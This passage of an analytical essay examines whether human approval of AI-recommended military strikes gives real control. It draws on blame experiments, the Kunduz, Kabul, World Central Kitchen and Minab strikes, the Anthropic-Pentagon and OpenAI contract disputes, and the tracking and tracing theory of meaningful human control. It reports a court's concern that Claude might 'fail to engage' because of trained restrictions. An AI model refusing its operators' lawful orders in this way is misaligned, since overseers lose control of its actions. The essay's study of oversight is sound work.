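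In these results the machine partly escapes blame, as scapegoating requires, but its blame score was still 57 out of 100. Whether the human is blamed too much depends on how hard monitoring is. If watching a car that usually drives well dulls a person's attention, a human monitor deserves less blame than the story's readers gave. Those readers learned only that the monitor failed to act. Awad and colleagues did not vary how much time or information the monitor had.

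Other versions of the story suggest that people don't simply blame the nearest human. When the human drove correctly and the machine wrongly swerved into a pedestrian, the machine scored 84 and the human 19. Participants seem to have understood that correcting the machine was not the human's job in that car. When a human wrongly overrode a machine that was driving correctly, the human scored 87 and the machine 16.

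If a weapon picks its own target and kills a busload of commuters, the case resembles the one in which only the machine erred. Once a rule requires somebody to approve the strike, the same wrong label produces two errors, one by the software and one by the person who was supposed to catch it. On these figures, the public would then blame the software, or the company behind it, less than if there had been no approver. An approver who saw the minibus only as a grey rectangle on a screen would count as having erred just as easily as one who ignored another drone's picture.

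Awad and colleagues suspect that juries will be too lenient with car manufacturers when the human and the machine both err, and suggest that governments may have to set safety standards instead. They conjecture that the same pattern of blame could extend to soldiers working with machines, but did not test this. The pattern may not hold for every decision in war. When the drivers in their third study had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, people blamed humans and machines about equally, and a judgment about proportionality looks more like that dilemma than like a mistake about what is in the road.

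Later research on vehicles is mixed. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) summarizes research finding that people assign less responsibility to humans as automation increases, partly because they think the humans have less control, but that some human responsibility remains even at high levels of automation. In one experiment it describes, participants held manufacturers and the government more responsible when an autonomous vehicle caused a crash than when a human driver did. So people do assign less responsibility to humans when they can see that those humans lack control, but an approver's lack of control is easy to overlook because the approver did press the button.

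### Blame in war

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) reports the closest experiment to a weapons case, a questionnaire based on Sparrow's thought experiment. In its story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. Half the participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and the other half read that it was EMEX2, an AI system capable of making its own decisions. The final sample was 307 people from the United States, Japan and Germany, after Kneer and Christen excluded those who failed attention checks or answered too fast.

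Participants thought the bombing was equally wrong in both versions. They held Woods much more responsible than EMEX2, but on average they rated EMEX2's moral responsibility above the midpoint of the scale, although Sparrow and most other philosophers think a machine cannot bear any. In all three countries, participants held the general moderately more responsible when the pilot was EMEX2 than when it was Woods. In the United States and Germany, the general's rating was clearly above the midpoint only when the pilot was a machine.

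A human at the point of attack therefore seems to draw responsibility away from the commander. That is fair in this story, because Woods knowingly committed a war crime. An approver misled by a label would be in a different position, but the experiment does not include one. A third version, in which EMEX2 recommends the attack and Woods approves it after 20 seconds, would test whether Woods's presence still reduces the blame on the general.

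Removing the human did not return all the responsibility to the general either. The general who sent EMEX2 was still rated less responsible than Woods was as pilot, and participants assigned some of the difference to the machine. Kneer and Christen cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which superiors escaped punishment more easily when they delegated a task to a machine than to a person, and warn that people with dubious motives could exploit this to shift blame onto the AI. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, likewise found that people blame an AI more if they see it as having something like a human mind, though her cases were not military. Describing a weapon as "deciding" may therefore protect the people who deployed it from blame.

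The psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues studied blame for the choice itself. In their story, a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent must either launch a strike that targets terrorists but may kill a child, or cancel it and risk a terrorist attack. As *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* summarises the results, participants blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, while the artificial agents received similar blame for either choice. Malle's group suggests that people see a human pilot as part of a chain of command that can justify a launch, and are less likely to see a machine that way.

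If approvers expect the public to react like these participants, they have a reason to approve. The chain of command protects a pilot from blame for a strike that kills a child, but a pilot who refuses and lets an attack happen is blamed alone. This is nearly the opposite of what the idea of a crumple zone predicts. Both predictions can be right, because Malle's participants judged a deliberate choice whose risks were known in advance, while the crumple zone idea concerns blame after an accident. The minibus strike is an accident, and everyone in the chain of command who would have defended a justified strike has an interest in calling this one an individual's mistake.

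### Three strikes without a known AI recommendation

Early on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people by the charity's count. The crew was supposed to attack a building that the Taliban had seized. General John Campbell, who commanded American forces there, said the coordinates had led the aircraft's targeting system to an open field because the aircraft was far from its usual position. The crew searched by eye for a building that fitted the description and settled on the hospital. When the aircraft moved closer, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept to the one they had chosen. About a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters, where staff had a list of protected sites but did not notice the match.

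Automation played a part at Kunduz, but almost the opposite of the one that critics of human approval fear, which is that operators will defer to the machine. The system's first result was wrong, and the crew had stopped consulting it by the time it produced the right one. There is no sign that any software recommended the target.

US Central Command announced in April 2016 that it had disciplined 16 officers and enlisted personnel, including a general. The penalties included removal from command, reprimands, counselling and retraining. Nobody faced a court martial. Central Command's commander, General Joseph Votel, said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. Médecins Sans Frontières said the penalties were out of proportion to the deaths and called for an independent inquiry.

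On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops at Kabul airport, an American drone destroyed a car in the city and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Operators had followed the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, for about eight hours and mistook his ordinary errands for preparations for another bombing. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already believes). He found no violation of the law of war. In December the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone. AI has no role in any official account. Eight hours of human observation did not prevent the mistake, which is a reason to doubt reforms that only give operators more time.

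On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones struck three cars in Gaza one after another, killing seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen, which had agreed its movements with the army. Within days, the Israeli military published findings that its forces had wrongly believed gunmen were in the cars and that the attack broke the army's own procedures. It dismissed two officers, a major responsible for the brigade's fire support and a reserve colonel who was the brigade's chief of staff. It reprimanded the commanders of the brigade, the division and the southern region, the last of them a major general. It announced no prosecutions at the time. World Central Kitchen asked for an independent commission. The Lavender allegations appeared two days after the strike, but in the army's account, people misread what they saw from drones, and no public evidence shows that software recommended the convoy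 as a target.

### Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The most detailed account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg reconstruction based partly on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation. It reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a report by the Spanish agency EFE, lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 staff members, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic.

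The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite pictures show that by 2017 walls separated it from the base, and by 2018 it had a football pitch and markings for children's games. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still classified the site as military when staff fed it into Maven, Palantir's decision-support system, which included the site among its recommended targets for the first day.

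Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. That is automation bias by omission. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it. It also says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a function that looks for such inconsistencies.

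Other people had made the mistake easier to make. The government wanted an overwhelming first blow, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the teams that work to prevent civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No member of those teams looked at the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and nobody knows whether one would have caught the error.

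Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders would normally examine such a target before launch crews act. Human involvement did not prevent the strike, and so far no one has answered for it. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported that the Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March under a general from outside Central Command. Investigators interviewed service members who took part in the strike, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

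In September, officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. In October, sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. A House bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completion, so the 30 days would never begin if the investigation stayed open.

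On 27 November the report was still unpublished, according to EFE, and the United States had not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command and ordered the investigation, had linked the impact to an American attack when he spoke to the House in May. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to regard the strike as a war crime. It said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". In late November an Iranian court held the first hearing in a civil case brought by victims' families. No public report mentions an American of any rank being punished for the Minab strike.

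### Scapegoats, accountability or impunity

| Strike | Deaths | Who investigated | Known penalties | Known role of automation or AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz, 2015 | 42 | The US military | 16 people disciplined, up to a general; no trials | The gunship's targeting system first pointed to a field; no AI recommendation known |
| Kabul, 2021 | 10 | The US Air Force's inspector general | None | None known |
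| World Central Kitchen, 2024 | 7 | The Israeli military | A major and a reserve colonel dismissed; three senior commanders reprimanded | None known |
| Minab, 2026 | More than 150 | The Pentagon, unpublished; a UN mission | None known | Officials say staff relied too much on Maven; Palantir denies fault |

None of these strikes produced a clear scapegoat. The two officers Israel dismissed come closest, because the generals above them kept their posts and the officers were probably not the only ones responsible for the failure to pass on the convoy's route. But those generals were reprimanded, and if the army's account is right, the dismissed officers had helped to break its rules. Distrusting that account, which the army wrote about itself, gives more reason to suspect scapegoating but does not prove it.

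Kunduz comes closest to accountability. Investigators explained in some detail what had gone wrong, and personnel from enlisted ranks to a general received penalties. But the penalties were mild for 42 deaths, and the same armed forces imposed them. After Kabul, an inquiry gave an explanation, but nobody faced consequences. This partly qualifies as accountability, since the Pentagon could have punished people and chose not to. The public has not received an explanation for Minab.

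In these few cases, little or no punishment is therefore the more common outcome. Humans made the decisions in Kabul and no one was punished for them, although supporters of mandatory approval promise accountability. Armies have mostly protected the person who approved the strike, along with everyone else, whereas critics expect them to scapegoat that person. Heller's point about honest mistakes explains part of this, but secrecy explains more, because a newspaper can hardly vilify an approver without knowing their name.

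Public blame for the Minab strike has so far fallen on senior officials and on Maven. More than 70 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth about civilian deaths in Iran, and the father of a pupil killed in the strike told EFE that he wanted President Trump to apologise and stand trial. In Elish's civilian cases, officials and reporters pointed to an operator within days, whereas the Pentagon has not identified one for Minab.

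Four strikes are too few to show how often any of this happens. They involved only two armies, and all four became international scandals, which puts pressure on an army both to punish somebody and to defend itself. Lesser-known strikes may have ended careers quietly or may never have led to an inquiry. Most importantly, Minab is the only one of the four in which AI reportedly shaped the decision, so these cases barely test whether approvers take the blame for software. The reprimand proposed for the Patriot director in 2003 is a better example of a crumple zone, and the pilot killed in that case was American.

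The Minab report could change this assessment. If only analysts who trusted Maven are punished, while those who set the pace and cut the review teams keep their posts, Minab will be the clearest case of military scapegoating on record. If commanders and officials also answer for those decisions, punishing a careless analyst would be fair.

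## Claims of human approval as public justification for military AI

The Pentagon has not published its report on Minab, but its officials have told the public several times this year that humans decide what American forces hit. Armies use such assurances to make military AI acceptable before anyone has been blamed for anything.

Suppose a reporter asks an army spokesperson whether a computer killed the people on the minibus. The spokesperson truthfully replies that a human is always in the loop and that an officer approved the strike. The reply reassures people who fear killer robots, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant", according to NDTV. It also attributes the decision to a person, so people can understand the strike as something familiar, an officer's mistake. After this reply, the reporter will probably ask who the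 officer was, and may not think to ask how often the software mislabels vehicles or how often officers refuse its recommendations.

The claim that a human is "always" in the loop can mislead the public without being false. People who hear it tend to imagine careful judgment, but it is equally true when the approver has 20 seconds to look at a grey rectangle on a screen.

### Villar's argument

Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, calls the result "illusory legitimacy". Villar, a doctoral candidate in international law at the University of Aberdeen, argues roughly as follows:

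1. Humanitarian law requires the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack to judge whether it is lawful.
2. That judgment depends on context. A civilian who joins the fighting loses protection only while taking part, so it matters what the person is doing now.
3. Decision-support systems that learn from data select the features they treat as relevant and produce a target profile ready for attack. An operator who works from the profile does not get the context.
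4. The operator's approval is therefore not the judgment the law requires.
5. The public accepts an army's conduct as legitimate if soldiers seem to take due care to spare civilians. It distrusts autonomous weapons because machines seem incapable of such care.
6. A human approver makes it look as if somebody is taking that care. Since the approver cannot, the legitimacy is an illusion.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which holds only for some arrangements. Villar accepts that people can judge properly when a system merely presents information, so the problem arises when the approver has a finished profile and little else to look at. If a second drone is overhead, the approver in the strike cell can see the commuters regardless of the profile. The step is much more convincing when software has selected a man from phone records, because no camera can show whether he belongs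 to an armed group.

Villar's further claim that decision-support systems undermine human judgment as much as autonomous weapons do seems too strong. In the hypothetical test of a thousand recommendations, the approver with 20 seconds stopped 20 of the 100 wrong attacks, whereas an autonomous weapon making the same errors would have carried out all 100. The legitimacy that human approval provides is illusory to the extent that the public believes the approver stops nearly all wrong attacks.

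Villar calls the human in the loop a "pretext", but armies have other reasons to use this software, including the large volume of data that Villar mentions. The argument doesn't depend on bad faith, because officials may sincerely believe that approval protects civilians and still be wrong about how much.

### The same pattern in civilian government

Ben Green reached a similar conclusion outside the military. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and found that people generally cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. As a result, he argues, the policies legitimise flawed algorithms without fixing them. An agency feels safer adopting a tool because somebody will check it, and the agency and the vendor can then avoid responsibility for any harm it does.

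Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all, produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and let the public review both. An army that followed this rule would have to test its approvers before citing them as a safeguard.

His evidence consists of policy texts and earlier research on how people use algorithms. It gives stronger support to the claim that oversight often fails than to the claim about legitimacy, because it does not show that any particular agency would have rejected its algorithm if no human had been checking.

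### The official reply

American officials say that human approval is genuine and that commanders make the decisions. According to NDTV, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, made a similar promise when he announced a new network of AI agents for the armed forces. An appendix to the targeting doctrine of April 2026 warns that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking".

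Approvers may be better informed with the software than without it. Lee (2026), in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, quotes Gregory Allen, an architect of the Pentagon's AI policy, as saying that the armed forces collect more data than they have "trained eyeballs" to look at. Software can now almost write the first draft of an intelligence report for an analyst to review. Without it, much of the footage might go unwatched, so Villar's third step may compare the approver with an ideal analyst who never existed. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could also catch errors. For example, it could compare a target with public maps and flag anomalies for a human, a check that might have flagged the school at Minab.

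Officials and critics are partly addressing different questions. When officials say that commanders are in charge of every decision, they tell the public who has the authority. Villar asks whether that person knows enough to use it. To answer that, officials would have to say what approvers see, how long they look and how often they refuse.

The official's statement also covers only "AI technologies". Aegis in Auto-Special mode and Patriot in auto-fire mode select and engage targets by themselves, so the statement is accurate only if the department does not count them as AI.

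### Anthropic's line

In 2026, the Pentagon and its supplier Anthropic argued publicly about human control of weapons. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's model Claude in military operations since 2024, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). Anthropic reportedly asked how the Pentagon was using Claude, and officials began to worry that the company might try to restrict that use. They then asked AI companies to permit use of their models for "all lawful purposes", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

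Anthropic's chief executive refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) insisted on two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely". He wrote that such weapons may prove critical to national defence, but objected that current AI is not reliable enough to power them and that the necessary guardrails do not exist. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability, and that the department had not accepted.

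The exception left a lot of military work unaffected. Amodei praised the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine and said the armed forces already used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, among other things.

Villar says this line "seems to suggest" that human authorisation is the central safeguard. Amodei never wrote that approval is enough, but he separated acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones partly by whether a human remains in the loop. A model too unreliable to choose targets alone will also make errors when it recommends them, and nearby civilians depend on the person checking its recommendations. Amodei's statement sets no standard for that checking. But the dispute was about what Anthropic would refuse, and a company may reasonably refuse the worst use first.

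### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI announced its own deal two days after Amodei's statement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines, including a ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract language it published is narrower and says the department will not use the AI to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

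The clause prohibits nothing where no rule requires human control over a weapon, so its effect depends on how often a rule does. Directive 3000.09 does not require anyone to approve each attack, and American delegates in Geneva rejected the term "human control" the following week.

OpenAI says its models cannot end up powering autonomous weapons because it runs them only in the cloud and not on devices in the field, keeps its own safety filters, and has security-cleared staff "in the loop". The cloud restriction is a real obstacle because it keeps the models off the weapons themselves. It would not by itself prevent a model in the cloud from choosing targets for a weapon that stays in radio contact, so in that case the safeguard would be OpenAI's filters and staff. The staff "in the loop" are engineers and safety researchers, not people who approve attacks.

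OpenAI also says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so its models would remain subject to current standards even if the government relaxed them. In the published clause on weapons, only the sentence on testing gives the directive's date. Within days, *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examined whether a contract can fix legal standards in this way. Even if it can, it would preserve a policy that already allows weapons to attack without human approval.

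According to Lee, Anthropic said the compromise wording it was offered would have let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will". It isn't clear whether OpenAI accepted the same wording. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal, and it opposed punishing Anthropic.

The two companies disagreed about how to enforce a limit on autonomous weapons, but both limits would let the Pentagon use either company's model in the strike cell to recommend the minibus as a target, provided a human approved the strike.

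### The government's case

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's stance "fundamentally incompatible with American principles" in a social media post. On 3 March he formally declared the company's products a supply chain risk, and the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove them, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

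The government's argument was mainly about who controls the armed forces. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" as expected, because Anthropic had trained restrictions into the model. The dissenting judge thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds in safety limits.

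The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had ruled for Anthropic in August, under a different statute that requires an adversary's involvement. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the court described the record the government submitted to justify its actions as "slim".

Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, welcomed the September ruling and said it would keep companies' opinions out of the chain of command, MeriTalk reported. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not a software supplier. If commanders decide everything, however, they can also decide that a weapon needs no human approver. The government was defending its right to choose when a person judges a strike, even though the public hears a promise that a person will judge each one.

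### Assurances during the war with Iran

The argument was still going on when American forces used AI in the war against Iran. On 5 March, Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that Central Command was using various AI tools and had hit more than 2,000 targets. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in a video released on 11 March that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot and what not to shoot".

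Cooper did not name the AI systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. They reportedly included Maven and Claude, which the department had just ordered removed from its systems.

Cooper put the total at more than 5,500 targets, or about 460 a day over 12 days. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 77 hours a day, or ten people working eight-hour shifts. A command with tens of thousands of troops could find ten people, so the pace alone does not show that approval was nominal. Cooper's statement also does not show that anyone spent ten minutes on a target. He did not say whether the command used the time AI saved to check targets more carefully or to attack more of them.

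On 16 April Cooper told reporters about teams that used AI to sift information and speed up decisions, and said that "humans are always in the loop in this process", according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). He probably meant the same as in March, but this wording is a weaker assurance, because an analyst who reads the software's summary is in the loop of that process without deciding on any strike.

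At a Senate hearing on 30 April, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand complained to Hegseth that she had not yet heard him say he would "not allow AI to make final targeting determinations". President Trump had told *Time* magazine earlier that month that he would not allow AI to make lethal decisions.

The Pentagon's plans do not guarantee human approval in the future. Allen says the United States has no policy against developing offensive autonomous weapons, only a requirement for extra scrutiny. According to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, on 30 September Hegseth ordered work on a path to an autonomous warfare command, and the next day the Army issued guidance to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires", meaning weapons such as artillery and missiles, by the 2028 fiscal year. A gun can drive and aim itself while a person still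 picks its targets, so the plan is compatible with what Cooper said, but also with removing that person later.

### Does the assurance persuade anyone?

Villar's fifth and sixth steps are claims about what the public believes, so experiments can test them. The March 2021 survey experiment in *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* comes fairly close to doing so. It varied whether a country used drones tactically, for example to defend its troops in a declared war zone, or strategically, to kill terrorist leaders elsewhere. It also varied whether the country limited its own strikes or accepted limits shared with other countries.

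In one experiment, people judged strikes more legitimate when the country at least appeared to be under stronger outside control. The public could even absolve a country of blame for civilian deaths when it accepted shared limits on tactical strikes. This supports Villar's suspicion that appearance matters. But the person who approves a strike belongs to the army carrying it out, so the experiment gives officials more reason to invite outside scrutiny than to mention the approver.

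Participants in Kneer and Christen's study judged the bombing of surrendering soldiers equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or a machine, so a human decision did not make an obvious crime more acceptable. It might do more to make a strike acceptable when it is unclear whether the strike was wrong, as it usually is when a spokesperson first describes one. In Awad and colleagues' study of car accidents, people blamed the machine less when a human shared the driving, and a weapons supplier might hope that human approval would reduce blame for its system in the same way.

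A direct test would be to give three groups the same story about a strike that software recommended. One group would read that no human approved it, another that an officer approved it, and the last that an officer approved it after 20 seconds. If support rose when the story mentioned the officer and fell back when it mentioned the 20 seconds, the increase would have depended on what people imagined the officer did, which is the illusion Villar describes.

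### What outsiders can check

Some of these assurances refer to documents that anyone can read. Others refer to events that only the armed forces recorded.

| Assurance | What the public can see | Who could check the rest |
|---|---|---|
| American policy keeps human judgment over the use of force | Directive 3000.09, which does not require approval of each attack | Not needed for the text; the Pentagon for how units apply it |
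| OpenAI's models will not power autonomous weapons | The contract language that OpenAI published | OpenAI, through its filters and staff, and the Pentagon |
| Humans made the final decisions on strikes in Iran | Cooper's statements and the number of targets | The Pentagon and any investigator with access to its records |
| A human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" | Bloomberg's account of the unpublished doctrine | The Pentagon, which also decides what counts as critical |

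Vague wording, like secrecy, can make these claims hard to check. Cooper's claim in March was specific enough that a single strike no human had decided on would disprove it. The claim about "critical operational decisions" is much harder to disprove, because an official could say that a strike without an approver was not a critical decision.

At a Washington hearing on 16 September, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Outsiders cannot tell from the number of targets whether the critics are right, or whether analysts examined each of Lavender's targets independently, as the Israeli military has stated.

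An inquiry sometimes lets the public check an assurance of human involvement after the event. The Air Force's inquiry into the Kabul strike showed that humans had made the decision and that they were wrong. Such an assurance can therefore be true and verified but provide little evidence that the target was right.

A law would give investigators a firmer standard. In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed requiring a human to decide "when and how" autonomous weapons are launched. But the commander who launched a munition at six in the morning over ten kilometres of road also decided when and how, so that wording would not guarantee that anyone looked at the minibus.

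The most useful figures would be how many wrong recommendations approvers catch in tests with known answers, and how long they usually take to decide. Armies have a fair reason not to publish these figures, since an enemy who knew which errors approvers miss could build decoys to cause those errors. That reason doesn't apply to an inspector general or a legislative committee that can read secret documents. Either could then tell the public whether the approvers had passed.

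## Tracking and tracing as a test of human control

An inspector who tests a unit's approvers learns how many wrong recommendations they catch, but still needs a standard for judging whether anybody controls the unit's strikes. Five years after campaigners began asking for "meaningful human control", two philosophers at Delft University of Technology proposed two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). Roughly, tracking requires a weapon to respond to the right human reasons, and tracing requires somebody to understand the weapon and know that they answer for what it does.

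Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that being in the loop is not enough for meaningful human control. A person may be able to influence one step of an attack but not the step that matters most morally. They may also have too little information or too few options, or be unable to react properly in the circumstances.

### Control as responsiveness to reasons

The theory adapts the work of the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who in 1998 set out when people are responsible for their everyday actions. On their view, a person needs *guidance control* over an action to be responsible for it, meaning that the process leading to the action responds to reasons and is the person's own.

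Fischer and Ravizza test for control by asking what the process behind someone's behavior would have done if the reasons had been different. Suppose someone with agoraphobia, a fear of going out in public, sees a person in the street whom they could rescue without serious risk. They agree that they ought to help, but the fear keeps them indoors, and would do so even if they had a much stronger reason to go out. They therefore have little control over staying in.

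The process is a person's own if they accept that it affects the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for its effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because they chose to rely on it. A brainwashed person fails this part of the test, even if they respond to reasons very well, because the reasons belong to whoever brainwashed them.

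Fischer and Ravizza were writing about whether the process in one person's mind that leads to an action responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to people and machines working together. In the strike cell, the test would be whether the approver, the screen, the software and the missile together respond to reasons.

### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it is "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software or equipment separate a person from the final effect. It must also be possible to demonstrate and verify this responsiveness, so an army's assurance alone would not be enough.

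The term "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Suppose a viewer leaves the room when Roger Federer is one point from winning a Wimbledon final. Rain stops play, and the BBC shows a recording of the previous year's final, which Federer won against the same opponent. The viewer comes back, sees him win the recorded match and turns off the television, believing he has won this year's final. Federer then wins the real match. The viewer's belief is true and reasonable, but it fails Nozick's test because they would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

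A method of checking for children at a target has to pass a similar test:

- If there were children at the target, the method would report them.
- If there were none, it would not report any.

The attack must also depend on what people have reason to do about the report. If the supposed children were young men carrying explosives, and this gave the commander a lawful reason to attack, the system would have to be able to change its behaviour accordingly.

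A good record therefore does not prove tracking. In one example, machine-learning software learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and classified new ones correctly. It was relying on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. Software trained on troop carriers photographed in mud and minibuses photographed on tarmac could make the same mistake, and nobody would notice until it classified a minibus on a muddy road as a troop carrier.

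A weapon can fail tracking even when somebody fully understands it. Suppose an army engineer lays a mine on a path to stop enemy soldiers. She knows that it explodes under any sufficient weight and that people will blame her if it kills a farmer. If a farmer steps on it, the mine will explode even though she has every reason to spare him.

Fencing off the path would help because fewer farmers would step on the mine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this kind of remedy, suggesting that an automated car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it has a separate lane.

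### Tracing

Drunk drivers may be unable to control their cars at the moment of a crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink knowing that they would drive. Philosophers call this tracing because it traces responsibility back to an earlier decision. That decision can also be another person's, for example if somebody tampered with the brakes.

Van den Hoven had earlier applied this to pilots whose aircraft have software that steers them away from collisions. They can override the software but normally defer to it, because they have only a split second. Their main duty is to check beforehand that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips that check may be responsible for a collision, but one who checked and reasonably relied on engineers and inspectors for the rest may not be. Responsibility then goes back to the people who designed or maintained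 the system. Designers also have a duty not to make the check impossible or unduly difficult. In the strike cell, this would mean letting approvers find out how often the "hostile" label is wrong.

A system meets the tracing condition if at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy it satisfies both of these requirements:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have.
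- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them, or react to them in other ways, because of what the system does and the role they have.

A weapon can track well and still fail tracing. Suppose a navy buys a foreign missile that has hit warships and ignored ferries in every trial. The manufacturer's engineers know what would confuse it but assume that the navy answers for its use. The navy's officers accept that responsibility but think the missile cannot go wrong. If the enemy starts disguising warships as ferries, the officers do not know enough to withdraw the missile, and the engineers, who do, think it is not their job. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar split between programmers and commanders and call it a responsibility gap. They insist that tracing is meant to ensure that somebody acts to prevent harm, as well as to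 find someone to blame afterwards.

The words "in a position to understand" weaken the condition considerably, as "can be understood" weakened the September text in Geneva. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the condition more strictly, saying a weapon may be outside meaningful human control if its commanders do not feel that its actions are their own. A reviewer would do better to use the stricter version.

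### The minibus, with and without an approver

In the version of the strike where the approver sees only a grey rectangle labelled "hostile", the screen would have looked the same if the vehicle had been a troop carrier, and the approver would have made the same decision. The attack depended on the vehicle's heat and outline, which the software uses, and not on who was inside. Because the screen looks the same in both cases, the approver could add nothing. One mistaken strike would not by itself prove that tracking had failed, since even a good system errs sometimes.

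Whether tracing holds depends on what each person knew and believed. Suppose an inquiry found this:

| Person | Understands how the software fails | Accepts that they answer for its strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, from the test results | No, thinks the army answers |
| Commander | No, trusts the advertised accuracy | No, thinks the approver answers |
| Approver | No, instructors said the label was almost never wrong | Yes |

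Nobody meets both requirements, so tracing fails on the strict reading. A human approved the strike, and neither condition holds.

The result is different for an approver who could have called up a second drone's picture in five seconds but did not. Tracking is still poor if the unit skips that picture nine times out of ten, because the test applies to the process people actually follow, not the equipment they have. But tracing is satisfied if the approver knew what the picture was for and that they would have to answer for ignoring it.

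Both conditions can hold even when nobody approves individual strikes. In one such case, a commander launches a loitering munition over the same road for two hours, after soldiers have closed it to civilians at both ends. She had the road closed because she knows from the test results that the munition confuses minibuses with troop carriers. She accepts that she will answer for whatever it hits, and she would cancel the launch if the road had to reopen. A lost bus might still get through, but tracking requires the right response in enough cases, not in every case.

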